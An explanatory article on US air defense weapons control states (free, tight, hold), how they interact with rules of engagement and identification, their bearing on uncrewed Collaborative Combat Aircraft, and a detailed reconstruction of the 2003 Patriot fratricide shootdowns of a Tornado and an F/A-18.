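# Weapons control status and uncrewed combat aircraft

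## Weapons free, tight and hold, and the uncrewed aircraft they could govern

Weapons control status is a standing order that tells air defenders when they may fire. US forces use three states, called weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold, and a commander declares one of them for a particular area and time. The order applies to fighters on patrol, warships, missile batteries and even soldiers firing small arms at aircraft.

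Commanders set a weapons control status because they cannot approve every shot in a fast air battle. Cruise missiles and aircraft may arrive together from several directions, and a battery that had to describe each one to headquarters and wait for an answer would lose some of the time it needs to intercept them. So the commander gives a general permission in advance. If the permission is too wide, batteries shoot down friendly aircraft and airliners, and if it is too narrow, attackers get through. The right balance may change within hours, so the commander must be able to widen or narrow the permission quickly, without rewriting the whole defense plan.

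The US definitions come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a doctrine manual better known as Joint Publication 3-01. (A newer edition bears the date 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The definitions below follow the 2017 wording.)

### The three states

- Weapons free is the least restrictive state. Units may engage any target that nobody has positively identified as friendly.
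- Weapons tight is the normal state. Units may fire only on targets that someone has identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold is the most restrictive state. Units may fire only in self-defense, or when proper higher authority orders them to.

Weapons free allows fire on a contact that nobody can identify, while weapons tight forbids it. Under both, the rules of engagement define what counts as "friendly" or "hostile".

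Weapons free permits a crew to fire on targets it cannot identify but does not require it to. Weapons hold still allows a crew to fire in self-defense, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat as inherent in every set of weapons control procedures. They also note that under free or tight, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it, "friend or foe", so a ship's crew need not first establish who fired it.

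A joint force rarely has a single weapons control state. The area air defense commander, who runs the force's air defense, can apply different states at once to different weapons and blocks of airspace. Doctrine allows for a weapons free zone around key government buildings while the surrounding region stays at tight or hold. It also allows one state for ballistic missiles and another for "air-breathing" threats, meaning aircraft and cruise missiles. The manual gives no reason for separating these threats, but a plausible one is that friendly pilots and airliners do not fly ballistic trajectories, so a permissive state against ballistic missiles puts fewer of them at risk, provided the radar has classified the object correctly. A battery commander may therefore be at weapons free for one type of threat and weapons tight for another at the same time.

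### What the state is not

Four other controls operate in the same battle, and people easily mistake them for the state.

Weapons control status operates within the rules of engagement and cannot loosen them. These rules are directives in which a competent military authority sets out when, and within what limits, US forces will start or continue fighting. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders can add measures for a particular mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a rule that restricts air-to-air shots at targets beyond visual range or across an international boundary. If the rules forbid shots beyond visual range, a pilot under weapons free still may not fire at a distant radar contact. Changes to the rules also need staff work and approval at the proper level, which is one reason to have a separate control that a commander can change faster.

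Air defense warning conditions forecast attacks by hostile aircraft or missiles. White means that an attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or already in progress. The area air defense commander sets a baseline, and the regional and sector commanders below may issue a higher warning for their own areas but never a lower one. Under the doctrine, a change of warning should not automatically prescribe any specific action, so red does not mean "weapons free". Weapons control status is one of seven matters for commanders to reconsider when the color changes; others include weapons readiness and whether to launch the aircraft on alert. A good argument for keeping warning and status separate, though the manual does not spell it out, is that the most friendly fighters are in the air during an attack, so a commander may well want to stay at weapons tight under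 a red warning.

Engagement authority is the power to decide to use a weapon against a particular target. The weapons control status describes which targets qualify, but the person with the authority to engage them may be several levels above the launcher crew. In the manual's example, the authority to engage cruise missiles and drones is delegated to short-range air defense units, while the authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher.

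Commanders often do try to approve every shot against aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe "centralized control" as the normal way for surface-based units to engage aircraft. Under it, a fire unit must ask a higher echelon for permission to engage each track (a sensor system's record of one detected object). The weapons control status matters more under "decentralized control", where the higher echelon monitors the units and intervenes only in exceptional cases, such as to stop two batteries from firing at the same bomber. Commanders accept this looser control to make it more likely that some unit will engage a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range.

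Fire control orders are the fourth source of confusion, and the one where a mix-up could do the most immediate harm. They deal with firing in progress, and the manual defines them for surface-to-air units. There are three main ones:

- "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to fire on a designated target.
- "Cease engagement", or "cease fire", stops the firing sequence against a designated target. The unit may go on tracking it, and missiles already in flight may carry on and intercept.
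- "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing. If it is technically possible, the unit must also prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting.

"Weapons hold" and "hold fire" sound almost alike but mean different things. Weapons hold restricts future shots across an area, and its definition has no provision for a missile already in flight. If a commander discovers after launch that the target is a friendly aircraft, changing the state to weapons hold will not protect the pilot. Neither will "cease engagement", which lets the missile continue. Only "hold fire" covers a missile in flight, and a crew can carry out that part of the order only if it has a way to redirect or destroy the missile.

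An invented case shows how the five controls fit together. A missile battery sits in a sector under a yellow warning and weapons tight. The sector commander holds engagement authority over aircraft, and the rules of engagement forbid shots across a nearby border. The battery's radar picks up a jet on the far side, and the sector's staff identify it as hostile. That satisfies weapons tight, but the rules of engagement still forbid the shot. When the jet crosses the border, the battery must still wait for the sector commander, who considers the track and orders "engage". The crew launches two missiles and prepares a third. The commander judges two to be enough and orders "cease engagement", so the third missile stays on its launcher while the other two fly on. A radio call then establishes that the jet is friendly and has a broken transponder. The commander must now order "hold fire" within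 seconds.

The warning condition did not affect any of these decisions. If it had changed from yellow to red halfway through, every permission in the example would have stayed the same.

### Collaborative combat aircraft in December 2026

The 2017 definition applies the state to "fighters" and does not mention pilots, as there was little need to at the time. The US Air Force has since ordered two types of uncrewed fighter into production under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft program.

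These uncrewed jets fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, which began flight testing in August 2025, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury, which followed in October, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The "Y" marks a prototype, and the production aircraft are the FQ-42 and FQ-44. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force announced development and production contracts for both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports a combined order of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The service wants at least 500 aircraft from this first phase, known as Increment 1, by 2032, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). Its fiscal 2027 budget request included $2.37 billion for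 the program, more than half of it for research and development.

An uncrewed wingman needs mission autonomy, the software that carries out tactics and mission tasks, as well as separate software that keeps the aircraft flying safely. The Air Force ordered the jets in June before it had chosen a primary mission autonomy provider. At the same time, it picked Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace to compete for that role, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). If an uncrewed aircraft is ever to apply a weapons control status by itself, its mission autonomy software would presumably have to represent that status.

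Both types have now fired a missile. The YFQ-44A fired first, launching an AIM-120, the standard US radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in California. The Air Force announced the shot on 15 July 2026, and many accounts give only that date, but the shot probably took place a few days earlier. The official photograph, titled *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, has an identification number that begins 260710. Such numbers normally start with the date of the picture, which suggests 10 July.

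Accounts also disagree about whether the missile was inert. An Air Force spokesperson said it was, according to Air Force Times, but D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, read the colored bands on the missile in the photograph as the marks of a live warhead and a fueled motor. An inert round can still have a working motor, so the dispute is over the warhead. Whether the warhead was live hardly matters for the test, because the target was digital and there was nothing in the air to hit.

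The YFQ-42A followed in November, over the range at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake, also in California, and also against a digital target. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, notes what was new: the missile came out of a bay inside the fuselage. The YFQ-44A has no such bay and carries its weapons under the wings. (Neither shot was a world first for this class of aircraft. Turkey and Australia had made similar firings with their own drones, as Rogoway points out.)

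Before each firing, crews flew the aircraft with inert missiles attached to see how it handled, and then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon. For the YFQ-44A, the checks included a simulated environment in which testers confirmed that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The firings are good evidence that an uncrewed jet can release an air-to-air missile on command. But firing at a digital target carries no risk of shooting the wrong airplane, so they are much weaker evidence about the problem that weapons control status exists to manage, which is a sky with friendly, hostile and unidentified aircraft in it.

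The same release says that only a human operator decides whether to fire any weapon, and also that the aircraft can run the employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

That operator may be a pilot with another aircraft to fly. In October 2026, Trevithick (2026) reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* that an F-22 pilot had, for the first time, controlled one of Anduril's jets from the cockpit, and that F-22s will be the first aircraft from which the Air Force directs its uncrewed wingmen in flight. A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stood in for the new types. The companies paid for that demonstration themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. The F-22 has one seat, so the same person must fly the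 fighter, follow the fight and make the added decisions that each wingman requires. This is the area commander's problem on a smaller scale, and it is why a standing permission for the wingmen is worth considering.

### Three kinds of weapon system

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end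 an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The word "autonomous" has another meaning in air defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say "autonomous operations" begin when a firing unit loses all communications with its higher headquarters and its commander takes full responsibility for the weapons under the existing rules and state and any earlier orders. A missile crew in that position is autonomous in this sense even if a person selects every target manually.

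## How each state turns an identification into permission to fire

A crew applying a weapons control status starts with the identity label on a track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a logic tree, the "ID matrix", that air defenders use to sort each track into a category such as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile and to follow it while it stays in the area. The label and the status in force together determine whether the crew may fire.

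| Label on the track | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No |
| Neutral | Yes on a literal reading, but other rules should forbid it | No | No |
| Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| Hostile | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" means only that the state itself does not forbid the shot; the rules of engagement or the holder of engagement authority still may. A "no" has an exception for self-defense and, under weapons hold, another for an order from higher authority.

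Weapons free and weapons tight differ almost entirely in whether they permit firing on unidentified aircraft, so that is mostly what a commander decides when choosing between them.

When the weapons control status forbids firing on an unknown track, the commander can still send a fighter to inspect it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate "commit authority", which is permission to prepare an engagement, from permission to carry it out, and they want units to use whatever time they have to resolve doubtful identities before firing. Defenders can identify many unknown tracks as friendly or hostile if they can wait a few minutes. The delay that weapons tight imposes matters little against a slow aircraft far out to sea but a great deal against a cruise missile about to arrive.

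### Neutral tracks

The neutral row covers tracks of aircraft that are, roughly, on neither side, such as foreign airliners. Weapons free permits fire at any target "not positively identified as friendly". Read literally, that definition lets a battery shoot down an airliner that everyone has correctly identified as neutral.

It is hard to believe that anyone intends this, and the surrounding doctrine suggests that they don't. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) repeats the joint definition of weapons free but inserts the law of armed conflict, in square brackets, next to the rules of engagement. That law prohibits attacks on civilian aircraft unless they have become military objectives. The same manual lists avoiding intercepts on neutral tracks as one of the main uses of "hold fire", the emergency order to stop firing. (It follows that the Army thinks a missile might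 sometimes be on its way to one.)

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want the air defense plan, the airspace plan and the rules of engagement to be consistent about aircraft in international air corridors. Civilian aircraft may use these corridors, even if an adversary operates them, until the proper authority closes the route and issues a notice.

Under weapons free, neutral aircraft are therefore protected only by the rules around the state, not by its one-line definition. Anyone who writes the definition out as a table has to add that protection separately. The newer edition of the joint manual may have clarified this, but outsiders can't easily check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, marks current joint publications as available online only to holders of a military access card.

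### Where the labels come from

Air defenders identify aircraft in two main ways. Positive identification uses physical evidence: a coded reply from the aircraft's transponder, a visual sighting, a radar technique that recognizes the aircraft without its cooperation, or a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report. Procedural identification uses the aircraft's behavior. Defenders assume that an aircraft is friendly if it follows an agreed route at the agreed height, heading and time. They may assume that it is hostile if it breaks these rules and nothing else positively identifies it.

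Suppose a friendly pilot's transponder fails. While she stays in her corridor, the defenders can still treat her as friendly by procedure. It is unclear whether this protects her under weapons free, because the definition requires positive identification, which a corridor does not provide. The answer would depend on the current rules of engagement. If she strays out of the corridor, the defenders may label her hostile, in which case weapons tight no longer protects her either.

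Weapons tight requires only that someone has identified the target as hostile under the current rules, not that the identification is positive. A commander can therefore loosen the defense without changing the control status, by accepting weaker evidence that a target is hostile. With loose enough criteria, weapons tight can come close to weapons free in practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may need to accept less certain identifications, and more friendly fire, to keep attackers from getting through.

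Mistakes can also spread from one track to others. Under "formation assessment", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe as "guilt by association", the defenders extend the label of one aircraft to others that fly in support of it. One mistake can therefore label several friendly aircraft as hostile, or several hostile ones as friendly. Patriot, Aegis and some other systems can also assign identities automatically. This saves time when the sky is crowded, but with no person checking each label it can lead to fire on friends and civilians, as the Patriot misclassifications of 2003 showed.

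Crews may also see different evidence. Data links carry different messages and operators' displays can show different information, so two crews under the same state may look at the same aircraft and reach opposite conclusions.

### What the errors cost

How much the choice of state matters depends on how often the labels are wrong and on how many of the aircraft are friendly or hostile. In an invented example, there are 100 aircraft, 80 friendly and 20 hostile. The defenders label 90% of the friendly aircraft "friend", leave 9% "unknown" and label 1% "hostile". They label 70% of the hostile aircraft "hostile", leave 28% "unknown" and label 2% "friend".

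Under weapons tight, crews may fire on any aircraft labelled "hostile", which includes 70% of the 20 hostile aircraft (14) and 1% of the 80 friendly ones (0.8). Under weapons free, they may also fire on aircraft labelled "unknown", which adds 5.6 hostile aircraft and 7.2 friendly ones, for totals of 19.6 and 8. Neither state permits fire on the remaining 0.4 hostile aircraft, which are labelled "friend".

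Now reverse the mix to 20 friendly and 80 hostile aircraft, and keep the error rates the same.

| Who is in the sky | State | Hostile aircraft that crews may fire on | Friendly aircraft that crews may fire on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 friendly, 20 hostile | Weapons tight | 14 | 0.8 |
| 80 friendly, 20 hostile | Weapons free | 19.6 | 8 |
| 20 friendly, 80 hostile | Weapons tight | 56 | 0.2 |
| 20 friendly, 80 hostile | Weapons free | 78.4 | 2 |

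In the mostly friendly sky, going from weapons tight to weapons free permits fire on 5.6 more hostile aircraft, but also on 7.2 more friendly ones. That is a very bad trade unless one of those hostile aircraft could destroy a city. In the mostly hostile sky, the same change permits fire on 22.4 more hostile aircraft and 1.8 more friendly ones. Staying at weapons tight there would forbid fire on 24 of the 80 attackers.

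The crews and their radars are equally good in both cases, but an unknown track is much less likely to be friendly in the second. In the mostly friendly sky, 56% of the 12.8 unknown tracks are friendly, compared with about 7% of the 24.2 unknown tracks in the mostly hostile sky.

The general condition is simple. Let *F* be the number of friendly aircraft and *H* the number of hostile ones. Let *w* be the number of attackers that the commander would let past in order to spare one friendly aircraft. With these error rates, weapons free is the better choice when

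0.28 × *H* > *w* × 0.09 × *F*

In the mostly friendly sky, this holds only if *w* is below about 0.78, meaning the commander would rather stop an attacker than spare a friend. In the mostly hostile sky, it holds for any *w* below about 12.4. A commander who would let five attackers past to save one pilot should choose tight in the first case and free in the second. One who would let twenty past should choose tight in both. The choice therefore depends on *w* as well as the mix of aircraft, and *w* will change with what the attackers are carrying and what lies beneath them.

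The commander also has to guess the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft. The force's own flying schedule shows roughly how many friendly aircraft are up, but the commander can only estimate the number of hostile ones.

Real errors would be less regular than these, partly because they come in batches. If a squadron loads the wrong transponder code, or if the defenders extend one bad label to a whole formation, several aircraft are in danger together. An average of 0.8 could mean that crews have permission to fire on four friendly aircraft one day in five and on none the other days. The error rates would probably also change with the mix, since an enemy who sends 80 aircraft is likely to send jamming with them, and jamming leaves more tracks of both kinds unidentified.

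The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that many friendly small drones carry no identification equipment and look similar or identical to the enemy's, so they recommend specific procedures for keeping track of friendly drones. If the 80 friendly aircraft in the example were small drones and half of them appeared as unknown, weapons free would permit fire on about 41 of them instead of 8. Weapons tight would still permit fire on only 0.8, as long as the defenders did not start treating every unidentified drone as hostile.

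To judge whether the weapons control state contributed to an accident, an investigator needs to know which state applied and how the crew had identified the target. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to U.S. Central Command's preliminary assessment (Slayton, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026). Iranian forces had just launched several drones and missiles toward shipping and American forces in the area. If the other crew had identified the F-16 as hostile, both weapons tight and weapons free would have permitted the shot, and the fault would lie with the identification. If they had classed it as unknown, only weapons free would have permitted it. Central Command's preliminary statement did not specify the label or the state, and its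 investigation continues, so the accident is so far evidence only of misidentification.

### Several states at once

The mix of friendly and hostile aircraft varies from place to place, so one state for a whole theater would be wrong for much of it. When the area air defense commander sets several states at once, a crew must work out which one applies to its weapon, the type of target, the location and the time before it looks at the identity label.

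The Joint Chiefs of Staff give no reason for a weapons free zone around key government buildings, but the arithmetic above suggests one. Planners can route friendly aircraft and airliners around a small zone, and if they succeed, an unknown track inside it is much more likely to be hostile than one fifty miles away. However, a friendly pilot who strays in with a broken transponder and a faulty navigation system could be shot down.

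Consider another invented case. An unidentified propeller aircraft is flying toward a capital city. Three units can reach it:

- A long-range missile battery is at weapons free for ballistic missiles and weapons tight for aircraft.
- A pair of patrolling fighters is at weapons tight.
- A short-range battery next to the parliament is at weapons free for anything within 10 kilometers of the building.

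When the aircraft is 30 kilometers out, none of the three units (the short-range battery, the long-range battery and the fighters) may fire. At 9 kilometers, only the short-range battery may. If someone identifies the aircraft as hostile at 30 kilometers, weapons control status no longer prevents the long-range battery or the fighters from firing. They need only comply with the rules of engagement and get approval from whoever holds engagement authority. If the long-range battery's radar mistakes the aircraft for a ballistic missile, the battery comes under weapons free for that target, even though no commander has changed its status.

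Using separate states for separate areas also requires crews to know where each area ends, but a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile can't see the edge of a weapons free zone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that crews who aim by eye often have no ready way to see airspace boundaries, and they advise planners to keep friendly air corridors out of range of units that rely only on visual identification.

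Planners can reduce the problem by using engagement zones to keep fighters and missile batteries apart. Each zone is a block of airspace where one kind of weapon is responsible for air threats, normally fighters in a fighter engagement zone and surface-to-air missiles in a missile engagement zone. The zones are a separate control from the state, but they affect how well a given state works, because a missile battery's identification errors can do less harm when fewer friendly fighters are in front of it. A joint engagement zone gives up this advantage by letting fighters and missiles engage in the same airspace. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider it appropriate only when commanders have high confidence in the shared picture of the battle and enough control to keep the missiles from engaging friendly fighters. Commanders may accept it anyway if low-flying cruise missiles force them to use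 every weapon they have.

Time matters for the same reason as place. When a large group of friendly bombers and fighters flies back over the defenders after a raid, some of the aircraft are damaged and may be unable to identify themselves. Weapons tight suits that half hour, but it is also a good time for the enemy to attack by following the returning aircraft in, so the defenders may send fighters to inspect the group before it reaches the batteries.

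## Patriot: control status, automatic mode and the 2003 shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was flying back to Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its transponder had probably failed, and the two men aboard did not know. A US Army Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both men. Three days later a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, and on 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. British and American investigators examined both Patriot shootdowns in detail, so we can examine fairly precisely whether a stricter weapons control status would have saved any of the three men.

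### From detection to launch

Patriot is the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles. A typical battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two people in the control station run the engagement. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, and the tactical control assistant helps with identification and fires the missile.

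Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, gives rough times for the steps:

- The radar and other sensors detect the target, which takes about 20 seconds.
- The officer checks the track's identity and, for a ballistic missile, where it will land. This takes between 10 and 60 seconds.
- The crew select a launcher and the system loads target data into the missile, which takes another 20 seconds.
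- The missile launches.

That adds up to between 50 and 100 seconds. Iraq's Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes to reach its target, which leaves between 80 and 190 seconds. The interceptor needs part of that time to fly, and a call to a distant headquarters could easily use up the rest.

### What automatic mode changes

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorize the engagement before Patriot fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

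Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error, since the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly jets and airliners, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for people to take part in each one. The Army was very pleased with the results. Hawley objects that the mode gives crews few points at which they can influence an engagement, short of stopping it.

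Mode and weapons control status are separate settings. The status determines which tracks a battery may fire on, while the mode determines what happens if the crew do nothing. Bertuccelli's slides show weapons control with its own indicator on a status panel in the control station, next to the defense condition and attack warnings.

Reasoning from the definitions alone, the combinations work out like this:

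| State | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Patriot may engage an unknown track if someone authorizes it | Patriot may engage an unknown track unless someone stops it |
| Weapons tight | Patriot may engage a hostile track if someone authorizes it | Patriot may engage a hostile track unless someone stops it |
| Weapons hold | The crew may fire in self-defense or on a higher order | A self-defense shot could go ahead without anyone deciding on it |

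The right-hand column is correct only if the automatic mode operates within the weapons control status. Public accounts do not explain whether Patriot's software ensures this or the crew must adjust the system themselves.

The mode, like the state, can differ by type of target. Hawley describes the batteries of 2003 as in automatic mode for ballistic missiles specifically. So a battery might be at weapons free and automatic for missiles, but at weapons tight and semi-automatic for aircraft. This is sensible as long as the computer can tell the two apart. If it classifies a fighter as a ballistic missile, both the looser state and the faster mode apply to the fighter.

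### Who has to give permission

How much a battery can do alone also depends on whether its headquarters approves each engagement (centralized control), steps in only when it has to (decentralized control) or is out of contact (autonomous control).

In 2003 each Patriot battery reported to a battalion, which ran the battle from a command post called the Information and Coordination Central. Above the battalion, the chain of command split between a land commander in Kuwait, who held operational command of the Army's batteries, and an air operations center in Saudi Arabia, which had tactical control of all air defense.

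Centralized control conflicts with automatic mode because the system can fire before headquarters replies to a request for permission. Commanders can prevent this by putting the launchers on standby, which blocks firing in either mode until someone returns them to ready. They adopted this fix after the Tornado shootdown, and it contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown.

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery that hit the Tornado was in "autonomous mode". Here the term meant only that the battery was largely cut off from its battalion. This usage is looser than the joint definition, because the battery could still reach the battalion by radio through a neighboring unit.

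### The Tornado

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the board's findings.

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base. As it started its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles detected it. Their display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly at them. They interrogated the track and got no friendly reply. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

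The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A Tornado met these criteria as it descended toward its base without sending a friendly reply. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter.

The reply was missing for two reasons. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted identification code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1 (these "modes" are unrelated to automatic and semi-automatic mode). The Tornado's equipment did not answer on Mode 4, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The battery could not fall back on Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety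 Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the codes normally arrived over the missing data link. Without it, the crew had to get them some other way and type them in. McCarthy also thinks the radio relay was too slow for anyone at the battalion to have identified the track in time.

The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a decision time of under ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but the board's is probably the better guide because the board was investigating this particular shot. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage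 early and trust the system.

The official summaries do not name the battery's weapons control status, but according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, only a right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The battery was therefore already working under something close to weapons hold toward aircraft.

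Sources conflict on whether a person fired. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile. U.S. Central Command found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", followed its procedures and rules of engagement, and was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the computer's mistake.

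Bertuccelli, by contrast, wrote that the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode, but the slides are dated 13 May 2004, one day before the British and American findings came out. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", though it was describing the whole war. Hawley's account is stronger evidence. He writes that putting launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown let the system "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that automatic was the usual setting beforehand.

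A person probably chose to fire at the Tornado. The Patriot's operating mode is less certain, because neither official summary gives it. The computer misclassified the aircraft, and the crew believed the classification.

### The F-16

Much less is public about the 25 March incident. A Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot, who thought the battery was the enemy's, fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt.

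Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that the system had identified the F-16 as a foe. The article appeared before the Army released any findings. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the system's mode or state, or how it classified the aircraft.

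If the report is right, it is odd that the battery did not shoot first, because Patriot in automatic mode, with its launchers ready, should engage a track that it has classified as a valid target. Perhaps the launchers were already on standby because of the Tornado, or the identification was not one that triggers automatic engagement. The pilot may also have fired before the battery could.

### The F/A-18

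Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes the problem as he saw it while embedded as a television reporter with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. In Kuwait he watched soldiers prepare to respond to an apparent ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The apparent missile was a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

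On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* past Karbala, in central Iraq, when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile. The battalion's command post designated it as one. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded it was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

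They should have given less weight to the agreement between the two radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce false ballistic missile tracks. If the two radars may be causing each other's error, a report from the second is much weaker confirmation than one from an independent source.

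The launchers were on standby at this point. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer running the battle at the battalion, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The tactical director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

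According to Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the command center instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs, whose unnamed Army sources had described the event ten months earlier, agrees with Hawley that the order was to bring the launchers up and that an automated launch of two missiles followed. CNAS gives the same version but relied partly on correspondence with Hawley, so it is not much of an independent check. Hawley's and Riggs's accounts still came by different routes, and they fit the official one if Central Command counted an order to ready the launchers as an order to fire. The automatic launch is therefore fairly well established, but the tactical director's intent is not. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

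It is also unclear what the missiles were fired at. Central Command found that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that the track was false, with no real object there, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 nearby. The two accounts may be closer than they seem, since radars following White's aircraft could have generated the false track.

The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the Patriots had launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display also showed the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further back and had time to look at the flight data, and they held their fire. The next day the battery near Karbala, which had lost contact with the battalion, saw fifteen ballistic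 missile tracks at once. It was under autonomous control in the full doctrinal sense, with authority to shoot, but its officers did not fire because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the only one of the three for which a weapons control status is reported. Riggs says that Patriot units were on "weapons free", but he explains this as meaning that a battalion could launch without higher approval. That describes engagement authority rather than control status, so either Riggs or the soldiers around him were using the term loosely, and his report is weak evidence of the actual status.

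### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

The Army asked its human-factors researchers to look at the shootdowns because it considered the rate of fratricide (firing on one's own side) unacceptable. Hawley's 2007 assessment gives the rate as 18%. Of the eleven engagements US Patriot units carried out in the war, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit the Tornado and the F/A-18.

*Machine Failing* gives a higher figure, three out of twelve (25%), because it includes the F-16 incident. Patriot fired no missile in that incident, so 18% is the better measure of how often Patriot fired on the wrong target.

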